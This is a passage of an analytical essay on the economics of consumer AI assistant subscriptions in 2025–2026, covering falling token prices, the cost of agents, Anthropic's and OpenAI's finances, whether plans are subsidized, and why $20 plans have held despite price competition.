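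The cost of using the best model has risen faster than the price of its tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even while tokens get cheaper. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending.

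In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost about 26 cents a task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the better Muse Spark 1.3 at 55 cents. Meta had not changed its token prices, so the newer model probably used more tokens per task. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis adjusts its index from time to time.

Muse Wonder came out in October and scored 44 in the November results at $6.95 a task. The first Muse Ember scored 8 points less at a fiftieth of the price, and Muse Ember 1.1 came within 3 points of Muse Wonder at about a ninetieth. Most people would not notice a 3-point difference in an ordinary chat, but they might if an agent were doing their taxes.

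Those who can wait pay much less for similar performance. Artificial Analysis has since recalculated its index on a harder scale. In *Muse Spark 1.3*, it now gives that model a score of 37 at its highest setting, which was Meta's best result in early September. About ten weeks later, Muse Ember came within a point of that score, and its input tokens cost 10 cents per million, compared with $1.25 for the standard version of Spark.

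A company can therefore lower its costs quickly if its subscribers will accept an assistant a few months behind the best. That makes the $8 and $5 plans look sustainable for chat. This approach helps much less with a $20 plan that people buy to get the latest model.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the fall in prices came from better technology and how much from thinner margins. They looked at open-weight models, which should sell for little more than they cost to run. If the price of all best-value models falls faster than the price of open-weight ones, the difference may be due to shrinking margins. They then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in chips and attributed the rest to more efficient models and software.

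The table applies this method to the figures in their paper. The three causes multiply together to give the total.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient models and software | 3.2 times a year | 3.3 times a year |
| Better chips | 1.4 times a year | 1.4 times a year |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 times a year | 11.7 times a year |

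The efficiency estimate is similar for both benchmarks, at a little over three times a year, which is some reason to believe it. The margin estimate is much less certain. On the math benchmark, the confidence intervals are 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight models and 5.3 to 25.9 for all models, and they overlap so much that thinner margins might explain none of the fall in price. The gap between the estimates for the two groups could also mean that companies with closed models found efficiencies that others hadn't.

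The chip figure is uncertain too. The researchers assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing each year. But the title of the Epoch article they cite refers to performance per dollar improving by about 30%, which would be a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the efficiency estimate for the science questions from 3.2 to about 3.5, too small a difference to change the overall conclusion.

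Better engineering can't fully explain the price cuts, although companies prefer to credit it. According to Franzen, OpenAI said that improvements to inference and caching had allowed it to cut the prices of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says that the newer models get better results with fewer output tokens. Both claims are plausible, but Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the first Muse Ember came out within seven weeks of each other at exactly $0.10 and $0.50. At least some of the companies were probably matching a competitor's price and accepting whatever margin that left, as with the $20 subscriptions.

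### What can keep getting cheaper

Some of these savings can happen only once. A company that charges $10 for something that costs it $4 can cut the price by 60%, but that uses up its whole margin. Chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Lowering a model's precision from two bytes per parameter to half a byte makes it four times smaller, but doing that again would badly damage the answers. In November 2024, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, expected costs to keep falling, perhaps more slowly, and was less sure about further gains from lower precision than from some other methods.

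Further discounts on cached input would also save very little on the top models. Cached input on Claude Fable 5.2 already costs 2.5% of the normal price.

Better chips should continue to help, but they improve by only 1.3 or 1.4 times a year, and the memory shortage could cancel some of the gain. Better training and distillation are the most promising sources of further large falls in cost. They account for much of the efficiency gain so far, and nobody has shown how small a model can be and still handle everyday questions well. They may help less with factual knowledge, since a small model has less room to store it.

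Serving the chat user on today's best models costs $32.40 a month. If the price of that level of ability keeps falling by a factor of 5.3 a year, the monthly cost will drop below $5 in about 13 months. If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.43 a year, it will take more than five years.

The best way to spot a slowdown would be to track, every three months, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on a fixed set of tasks. Artificial Analysis has most of the data, but it would have to keep running the old version of its index whenever it introduced a new one. If the cost fell less than about twofold in a year, that would suggest that little besides hardware was still improving. It would also suggest a slowdown if cheap models began taking a year or more to catch up with the best one, rather than a few months.

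List prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of running a model. Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, but it announced the current price as a temporary offer, so the increase won't mean the model has become more expensive to run. The prices several competing hosts charge for open-weight models would be better evidence. If those prices stopped falling while the models stopped improving, the companies would probably have run out of easy ways to cut costs.

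## Why a subscriber could still cost more to serve

A subscriber gets cheaper to serve only if token prices fall faster than the subscriber's use grows. The chat user who sends 30 messages a day costs $8.10 a month to serve at $2 and $10 per million tokens. If those prices fell by 90% and the same person used twenty times as many tokens, the monthly cost would double to $16.20. A $20 fee would then leave the company $3.80 instead of $11.90.

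Few people would type 600 messages a day, so chat alone is unlikely to produce that kind of growth. Agents could, because they keep using tokens after the person stops typing.

### How one request becomes millions of tokens

An agent can use about a thousand times as many tokens as a single chatbot exchange, according to *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026). Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. An agent works in steps, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and at each step the model processes everything so far. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or 2.55 million in all. That is 1,020 times as many as a chat exchange of 2,500 tokens, including the reply.

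Most of those tokens are repeats, which caching makes cheap, so the job costs far less than 1,020 times as much as a chat message. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, the input would cost $5.10 without caching and about 50 cents with it. If the model wrote a quarter of the new text itself, the output would add 25 cents. The total of 75 cents is about 80 times the cost of a chat message. One such job a day would still cost more than $22 a month at API prices, which is more than the fee for a $20 plan.

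The jobs that models can finish are also getting longer. METR, a group that tests AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

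If the length of job a model can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. If token use grew in proportion, and the price of a given ability fell 5.3-fold, the cost of the longest job a model could do would almost double each year. It could rise faster, because an agent that takes more steps also has more to reprocess at each one. In the example, 100 steps would take 10.1 million tokens, four times as many as 50. A model that succeeds half the time also needs two attempts on average. But companies can reduce the reprocessing by summarizing earlier steps. METR also measures what models can do on largely software tasks, not what subscribers ask for, and few households have a job that would take a programmer 27 hours.

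Evidence on actual use comes mainly from businesses. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900% in its registration statement, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. That figure means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Their use probably grew even faster, since many token prices fell. But a business can spend more by giving Claude to more employees, so the figure doesn't show that each person used nine times as much.

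Another of Anthropic's figures is closer to a household's experience. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who use Claude through an employer's Enterprise plan and don't write code average less than $75 a month. That is less than the price of four $20 subscriptions, for people who can use the assistant all day at work. Because the figure is what customers pay, Anthropic's cost to serve them is presumably lower. Anthropic also said that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer could run about two-thirds more tasks for the same money.

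### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Economists call it a rebound when people use more of something because it has become cheaper to use. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons described how more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's coal consumption.

Spending is price multiplied by use, so when the price halves, spending rises only if use more than doubles. Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with a number called elasticity, written ε. If use is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price, then spending is proportional to p^(1−ε), and a price cut raises spending when ε is above 1. For example, if the price falls to a quarter of its original level, use grows eightfold and spending doubles with an elasticity of 1.5, while use only doubles and spending halves with an elasticity of 0.5.

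Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That implies the average price fell by about 3% while use grew by about 52%. Most of that growth can't be a response to a 3% price cut, even though the pattern looks like a rebound, in which lower prices increase use enough to raise total spending. Anthropic was also gaining customers and releasing better models. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, credited "aggressive price cuts" for part of OpenAI's recovery, but it also credited new models and agents, and their effects are hard to separate.

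The usual theory that lower prices increase use fits flat-fee subscribers poorly. Another question already costs them nothing extra, so a lower API price gives them no reason to ask more. They use more tokens when the company raises their allowance, moves them to a model that reasons for longer, or adds a feature that runs in the background. How far savings lead to extra use therefore depends largely on the company's decisions.

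Employees with free access to AI at work are in a similar position, since their employer pays for each extra task. 科技刀哥 reported that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had encouraged staff to experiment widely, then pulled back when their internal bills grew quickly.

### An always-on agent for $20 a month

OpenAI began a real-world test of this problem when it opened dots, which Faisal called its always-on agent, to Plus subscribers. A subscriber can set up a dot in a minute and leave it working all month.

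The cost depends mostly on how often the dot calls a model and which model it uses. The table assumes that each check uses 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, at OpenAI's current API prices and without caching.

| How often the dot checks | Checks in 30 days | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times a day | 90 | $0.10 | $2.07 | $8.28 |
| Every hour | 720 | $0.83 | $16.56 | $66.24 |
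| Every five minutes | 8,640 | $9.94 | $198.72 | $794.88 |

These usage patterns are hypothetical, but they show how widely costs could vary. OpenAI has several ways to stay near the top left of the table. Ordinary software can check for a new internet bill and call the model only when one arrives. Luna can do the routine reading and pass the occasional hard question to Astra. With these methods, a dot that follows a few bills could cost less than a dollar a month, which a flat fee could easily cover.

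A dot that hunts for an apartment would be harder to run cheaply, because it has to open and compare many pages, and a subscriber who likes the results will probably give it more to do. If OpenAI still includes dots in Plus next summer without having cut the rest of the allowance, that will be good evidence that a $20 fee can cover background agents, but much weaker evidence if most subscribers never turn one on.

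### Chips, memory, electricity and loans

The price of computing can rise too. Training and inference both need chips, electricity and buildings, so a higher price for any of these raises the cost of answering a question. Memory matters especially for inference, because long agent jobs leave more intermediate results to store. When memory is scarce, a company either pays more for it or serves fewer people per chip.

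As a rough example, suppose the equipment for one chip, including its share of the server and network, costs $40,000, and the owner buys it with a five-year loan at 5% interest. The loan comes to $1.05 an hour. If the equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 12 cents an hour. If the owner rents it out for $3 an hour, the remaining $1.83 covers the building, staff, idle time and profit.

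| Change | Extra cost per hour | Share of the $3 rent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | $0.12 | 4% |
| Interest rate rises from 5% to 9% | $0.12 | 4% |
| Chips and memory make the equipment 20% more expensive | $0.21 | 7% |
| All three | $0.47 | 16% |

Even all three together would offset only a small part of the drop in a year when the price of a given ability fell fivefold. Equipment matters most, which fits the estimate in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) that chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data center's cost. Electricity gets far more public attention but affects the price of a token much less. It may matter more by limiting how quickly companies can open new data centers.

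A shortage can raise rents by much more than these costs do. If demand pushed the rent on the $3 chip to $6 an hour, every token it produced would cost twice as much, even though the chip and its power bill hadn't changed. Something like this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5 billion on computing capacity under short-term contracts. It said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year deals.

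Anthropic usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which compares the company to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. In October, Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount.

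Commitments on this scale could raise or lower the cost of serving subscribers. If people use more than Anthropic planned for, it has to rent expensive capacity at short notice or tighten limits. If they use less, it can serve subscribers at very little extra cost on idle chips it has already paid for.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table shows how much of this year's revenue Anthropic spent on computing. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figure. The third-quarter figure is calculated from the 77% increase that Strauss and O'Reilly give.

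| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | About $9.8 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%. Its much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is mostly an accounting effect of its rising valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

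Anthropic's compute spending probably covers training as well as inference. In early 2025 it came to 251% of revenue, which would be hard to explain if Anthropic were only answering customers' questions. Even if all compute spending in the third quarter had gone on serving customers, the gross margin would have been roughly 42%, before smaller direct costs such as payment fees. Some of that spending surely went on training, so the margin on serving customers was higher. The much higher figure that Palazzolo refers to in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must leave out a large part of the compute bill.

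This margin is for the whole business, and individual subscribers are a small part of it, so the company-wide results could be the same whether Anthropic makes or loses money on them. SemiAnalysis estimates that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue (Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*), which would have been $1.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would have lost $1.7 billion on subscribers, three times its operating loss, if they had cost twice what they paid, and made about $0.8 billion if they had cost half.

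OpenAI depends much more on consumers than Anthropic does, and it loses far more money. In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in the second quarter. In 2025 it spent about $2.60 per dollar, based on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The 2025 ratio isn't strictly comparable because the newer losses are adjusted. OpenAI's revenue isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's either, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some.

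OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). An agent that can work all day for subscribers at no extra charge could raise the company's costs while its revenue is flat.

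A loss of $10.9 billion still doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on subscriptions, because it could have lost that much whether or not its revenue covered the cost of serving users. If serving all its users and customers had cost $6 billion that quarter, OpenAI would have had a gross profit of $4 billion, and its loss would have come entirely from research, training, staff and other overhead. If serving them had cost $12 billion, it would have been $2 billion short before spending anything on training.

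Training costs the same whether a subscriber asks one question or a thousand, so it is no reason to charge heavy users more. But the company still has to fund it, because without new training its product would soon be outdated. Spread over 100 million paid subscriptions, OpenAI's third-quarter loss is about $36 per subscription per month, nearly twice the price of Plus. Subscribers won't have to cover all of that, because business customers and advertisers pay too, and investors are covering the loss for now. Still, the loss gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep some of the savings from cheaper inference.

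### Are subscriptions subsidized?

Megalaa and colleagues call today's plans "highly subsidized". People often support this claim with the firm's June test, in which a fully used $200 plan supplied tokens worth about $8,000 at Anthropic's API prices and up to $14,000 at OpenAI's. The test measures a heavy user's discount from API prices. Those prices include a margin, so the discount can be much larger than the seller's loss.

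SemiAnalysis's own break-even estimates imply that a subscriber can cost more to serve than they pay. 科技刀哥 reported that the firm put break-even for the most expensive plans at about 10% of the allowance for Anthropic and 5.7% for OpenAI. If a subscriber who uses 10% of the Anthropic allowance costs $200 to serve, one who uses all of it costs $2,000, a quarter of the $8,000 API list price. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about $3,500, also a quarter of the list price. SemiAnalysis therefore seems to assume that both companies keep about 75 cents of every dollar they charge for API use.

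The estimated loss depends heavily on that assumption. If the fee is F, the allowance is worth V at API prices and the API margin is m, the provider breaks even on a subscriber who uses a share F ÷ (V × (1 − m)) of the allowance.

| API margin | Cost of a fully used $200 Claude plan | Break-even use | Cost of a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8,000 | 2.5% | $14,000 | 1.4% |
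| 50% | $4,000 | 5% | $7,000 | 2.9% |
| 75% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 85% | $1,200 | 17% | $2,100 | 9.5% |

At any of these margins, the seller loses a lot on someone who uses the whole allowance. The table doesn't show whether the seller loses money on the plan overall, because that depends on how much the average subscriber uses. It probably doesn't lose money on ordinary chat users on a $20 plan. At a 75% margin, the chat user's $8.10 of tokens would cost the seller about $2 a month, and even if they always used GPT-6.2 Astra, the $32.40 of tokens would cost about $8. People who mainly chat are more likely to subsidize heavy users than to be subsidized.

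The size of the discount also changes quickly. In June, SemiAnalysis found that the tokens supplied by OpenAI's $200 plan were worth more at API prices than those supplied by Anthropic's. By October, it rated Anthropic's subscriptions at more than five times the value of OpenAI's. OpenAI had lowered an allowance in between, but it had also halved some API prices, which reduces the measured value of the same number of tokens.

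Losing money on some plans can make sense as marketing. Megalaa and colleagues think the goodwill from OpenAI's generous resets helped Codex grow, and that the pressure forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts to its own subscriptions more than once. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, however, an analyst named Rolfes expects Anthropic to drop subscriptions and charge by use. That seems more plausible for Anthropic, which earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses, than for OpenAI, but so far Anthropic has kept its flat fees and added credits to them.

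### The missing figures

The most useful figure would be the average cost of serving a subscriber on each plan, excluding training. If it is $7 on a $20 plan, the plan makes money even if a few subscribers cost $100. If it is $25, the company will eventually have to raise the fee, cut the allowance or make the models much cheaper to run. The median would also help. If the median were $2 and the average $25, a small group would be causing the loss, and the company could use limits or credits for that group without charging everyone else more.

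Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens it processes for customers or its revenue and cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require these figures, just as they require oil producers to report their output and production cost per barrel. That would help, but a company-wide average would combine a bank's coding agents with a student's homework questions. To test the claims about $20 plans, AI companies would have to report consumer subscriptions separately and divide their compute costs among training, paying users and free users.

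Growth in tokens per subscriber would indicate whether the bill is likely to rise or fall. If the price of a given ability keeps falling fivefold a year and the average Plus subscriber uses three times as many tokens of that quality after a year, the cost of serving them will fall by 40%. If dots and longer jobs raise usage tenfold instead, the cost will double.

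## Whether competition passes savings on to subscribers

A fall in the cost of running an assistant lowers the subscriber's bill only if the seller gains by cutting its price. That usually takes several sellers with similar products, customers who can easily switch, and enough spare capacity to serve those who do. A company whose chips are all in use has little reason to attract more customers. When OpenAI paused sign-ups for its $200 plan in September, a discount would have worsened the shortage. For nearly three weeks, the largest plan new customers could buy was the $100 one, Keverenge reported.

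### How much of a saving reaches the buyer

Suppose an assistant costs $8 a month per subscriber to run. If it were free, 320 people would sign up, and each dollar added to the price reduces that number by ten. A seller with no competitors would earn the most by charging $20. It would have 120 subscribers and make $12 a month from each, or $1,440 in total. If the cost then fell to $4, its best price would be $18, which would earn $1,960 a month, compared with $1,920 if it kept the price at $20. Each subscriber would therefore get $2 of the $4 saving.

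If many companies sell the same assistant, the price falls with the cost, from $8 to $4, because any company that charges more loses its customers. In a standard model for cases between one seller and many, identical companies each decide how many people to serve. With n sellers, the price is (32 + n × cost) ÷ (n + 1). The share of a cost change that reaches the buyer, which economists call *pass-through*, is n ÷ (n + 1).

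| Number of sellers | Price when the cost is $8 | Price when the cost is $4 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $20.00 | $18.00 | 50% |
| Two | $16.00 | $13.33 | 67% |
| Four | $12.80 | $9.60 | 80% |
| Very many | $8.00 | $4.00 | 100% |

Four sellers would pass on most of a saving they all share. But if only one of them cut its cost by $4, the price would fall by 80 cents. Savings from better chips that everyone can buy are therefore more likely to reach subscribers than savings from Google's own chips.

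These results depend on how customers respond to price. If a 1% price rise always drove away 2% of them, a single seller would charge twice its cost, so a $4 saving would lower the price by $8. The model also assumes that the assistant stays the same. Companies can instead pass on savings by improving the assistant or raising usage limits, as OpenAI has mostly done with Plus.

### The price cuts of 2025 and 2026

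The price cuts began in India. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go there in August 2025 at roughly $4.60 a month, and Google responded in December with AI Plus at under $5, according to TechCrunch's *Google just fired a warning shot in the AI subscription price wars*. Both companies brought their cheap plans to the United States in January 2026.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Launched Go in India at about $4.60 |
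| December 2025 | Google | Launched AI Plus in India at under $5 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Began selling Go in the US at $8 |
| January 2026 | Google | Began selling AI Plus in the US at $7.99 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Added a $100 plan |
| May 2026 | Google | Cut its top plan from $250 to $200 and added a $100 plan |
| May 2026 | Meta | Announced its first paid AI plans, at $7.99 and $19.99 |
| June 2026 | Google | Cut AI Plus in the US from $7.99 to $4.99 |
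| September 2026 | Meta | Launched an agent, Muse, with a free version and plans at $20 and $100 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Added a $500 plan |

Google (2026) promised subscribers to its top plan "the exact same capabilities" for $50 less. It cut the price of AI Plus by a larger percentage, 38%, to $4.99, and doubled the storage (Li, 2026, *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump*). When AI Plus launched in the United States, Google let subscribers share its benefits with up to five family members. If that still applies, a family of six pays about 83 cents each.

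Meta was moving from free to paid. The Decoder reported in May that it would test its plans in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, and *This is everything the Meta One subscriptions will offer* (Diaz, 2026) described a wider rollout in September. These were new charges for extra use, so they are more like new tiers than price cuts.

Since June the companies have mostly competed on usage limits. OpenAI doubled the allowances on its Pro plans at the end of October, and Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Neither company changed its monthly prices.

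News reports often mix these consumer prices with what developers pay. In June, PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) grouped Google's cut with reports that OpenAI was considering large reductions. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that those reductions included token prices, that OpenAI might make them only if Anthropic cut its prices too, and that OpenAI had not yet decided. *Meta Sparks A Price War* was also about the price of a model Meta sells to developers. OpenAI halved some token prices in September but kept Plus at $20.

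Developers probably get price cuts sooner than household subscribers because they can switch models more easily. A programmer can often send requests to a different model by changing a few lines of code, then compare the results and the cost. Household subscribers can't make that comparison, and their bills don't show how many tokens they used.

### Why the $20 plans held

Companies most likely offer several plans to sort customers by how much they will pay. Suppose that, of 100 people, 80 are casual users who would pay $6 for any plan. Another 15 are regular users, who would pay $8 for a small plan and $24 for anything larger. The last five are heavy users, who would pay $28 for a standard plan and $130 for a very large one. A company that sold only the very large plan could take in at most $650, from five people paying $130 each. With small, standard and very large plans at $5, $20 and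 $100, it would serve all 100 people and take in $1,200.

The cheap plan has to be less attractive to regular users than the standard plan. At $5, the cheap plan is worth $3 more to them than it costs, while the $20 standard plan is worth $4 more, so they choose the standard plan. If the company cut the cheap plan to $3, all 15 regular users would switch to it unless the standard plan also became cheaper or better.

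In the few weeks before it cut the price of AI Plus, Google added a YouTube subscription worth $8.99 a month to AI Pro. For households already paying for that subscription, this lowered the effective price of AI Pro to about $11 a month.

Sorting also explains the expensive plans, though they haven't raised every subscriber's bill. Before April, an OpenAI subscriber who needed five times the standard Codex allowance had to buy the $200 plan. The $100 plan halved that person's bill.

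Another possible explanation is cheaper models, which make a $5 plan affordable to run. But costs have changed greatly since 2023 without changing the price of Plus, and Google had no obvious cost reason to cut its top plan to exactly $200, the price OpenAI and Anthropic charged.

Or perhaps each company is afraid to cut its price first. A seller that earns $12 on a $20 subscriber would earn $7 at $15, so it would need 71% more subscribers to make the same profit. If the others matched the cut within a week, it would probably get far fewer. The companies wouldn't need a secret agreement, because they can see each other's prices. This fear may well explain why the standard price is $20 instead of $18 or $22. It explains the cheap plans less well, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all settled on about $8 and Google cut its price anyway. Its AI Plus plan had been on sale in the United States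 for only five months, so it probably had few existing subscribers who would pay less after the cut.

OpenAI still charges $8 for Go six months later, and Meta kept its $7.99 price. If people saw these assistants as interchangeable, a competitor's $4.99 price should have forced both companies to lower theirs. Brand, habit and differences between the products apparently give each company some freedom in setting its price.

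Scarce computing capacity also makes cheaper plans less attractive to offer, especially for Anthropic, which has no plan between free and $20. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing it uses for inference. On those figures, Anthropic earns about six times as much from the same chip when it serves other customers (0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, compared with 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25), so a $5 plan would make little sense while businesses are waiting for capacity.

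Competition on allowances is also weaker than competition on price because buyers can't easily compare what they are getting. Megalaa and colleagues noted that OpenAI had removed the usage multiples, such as "5x more", from its pricing page. They also found that Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's, which suggests that buyers are not well informed.

### What stops companies from charging more

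The free versions, which now include an agent, are probably the most important limit on prices. In May, Google offered Gemini Spark, its always-on agent, only on plans costing $100 or more. In September, Meta launched Muse with a free version, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) that the "vast majority of users" should be able to do what they need with it. OpenAI opened dots to its $20 subscribers in December. The lowest price at which Americans could try a large company's always-on agent fell from $100 to nothing in four months, though the agents differ and Meta could tighten its free limits later.

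Muse carries no ads, though Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Meta may also have settled on a lower top price than it first considered. PYMNTS reported in June that Meta was considering a $199.99 tier for an agent called Hatch. If Hatch became Muse, the top price at launch was half that.

Open-weight models limit prices less directly. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported that businesses were turning to Chinese and open-source models to save money, but few households will choose a model and a host for themselves. A new company could do this for them and sell a basic assistant for $3 a month, since tokens for the chat user described earlier cost about 37 cents a month on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its main difficulty would be persuading people to pay when ChatGPT has a free version.

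People who use more than one assistant can also move their work gradually. Someone who pays for ChatGPT and uses the free version of Gemini already knows what they would lose by canceling, whereas someone changing banks might have to take a chance on an unfamiliar one.

Chi-Hua Chien of the venture capital firm Goodwater Capital told TechCrunch that Google's chips, distribution and ability to bundle would squeeze companies that mainly sell AI. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to end up like the web's infrastructure companies, whose customers only wanted to "move my bits as cheaply as possible." That comparison fits developers better than household subscribers, who know which assistant they use and may be attached to it. Chien's firm would also gain if he is right, because it invests in consumer startups, which would benefit from cheap models.

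Google's low prices are good for subscribers as long as its competitors survive. If Google drove them out and then raised its prices, the increases would eventually offset what subscribers save today. That seems unlikely to happen soon, because Meta can also fund AI from advertising.

### What could make it easier to raise prices

The more information an assistant has about a subscriber, the more the subscriber loses by switching to another. In January, OpenAI advertised longer memory as a benefit of its Go plan, with more on Plus and the most on Pro. If it would take three hours to teach a new assistant about a family's allergies, schedules and finances, and the subscriber values an hour at $20, switching costs $60. If they expect to keep the new assistant for a year, it has to be $5 a month cheaper to make switching worthwhile.

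Competitors have a reason to make switching easier. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* page links to a tool for importing memories into Claude. If such a tool cut the work to half an hour, a discount of 83 cents a month would be enough to justify switching.

An agent could be harder to replace than a chatbot. Muse's users can grant it permissions for particular services, tasks or periods, according to Axios. Anyone who switched to another agent would have to set these up again. Economists expect companies in such markets to offer new customers bargains and charge them more once leaving becomes difficult. If a company expects to earn an extra $5 a month for two years from a subscriber who won't leave, it can afford to give up as much as $120 to win that subscriber. Today's cheap plans and generous allowances may partly be such bargains.

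Default placement gives some companies customers who never compared the alternatives. Google automatically gave AI Plus to many people who were already paying for two terabytes of storage. On the day Google cut the plan's price, Apple announced an upgrade to Apple Intelligence that runs on Gemini (Schenck, 2026, *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*). Defaults can also lower bills, since an iPhone owner who is satisfied with the built-in assistant may cancel a $20 subscription. But they hurt price competition if new companies can no longer get anyone to try their products.

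Few new companies could afford to compete with the leading AI developers. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Without that kind of money, a startup can offer a cheap chatbot built on someone else's open-weight model, but it can't train a competitor to Astra or Fable.

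### OpenAI puts revenue ahead of users

In his December 3 memo to staff, Brockman also made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's most important measure, rather than weekly users. Bloomberg saw the memo, and Constantin and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) both summarized it. Time-discounted revenue is expected future revenue converted into its value today. At a discount rate of 20% a year, $100 expected in two years counts as $69 now.

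That measure alone would not make a company very short-sighted. The pressure for quick results comes more from Brockman's instruction that most projects should look about six months ahead. A free user who might subscribe in 2029 adds little to a plan that short.

The new target won't necessarily raise the $20 price, because revenue usually peaks at a lower price than profit does. In the earlier example with a single seller, revenue peaks at $16 whatever the assistant costs to run, while profit peaks at $20 or $18, depending on that cost. OpenAI could raise revenue by selling more people a cheap plan.

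But Brockman also wrote that using computing power more efficiently would free more of it to earn money, which is not a promise of cheaper plans.

The new target gives OpenAI a reason to move chips from free users to paying ones, so tighter limits, more ads or longer waits for new features may come to the free version and the cheapest plans before Plus. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. But its annualized revenue is nearly 20% below target, so it can't afford to be as generous.

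### The case for regulating the price

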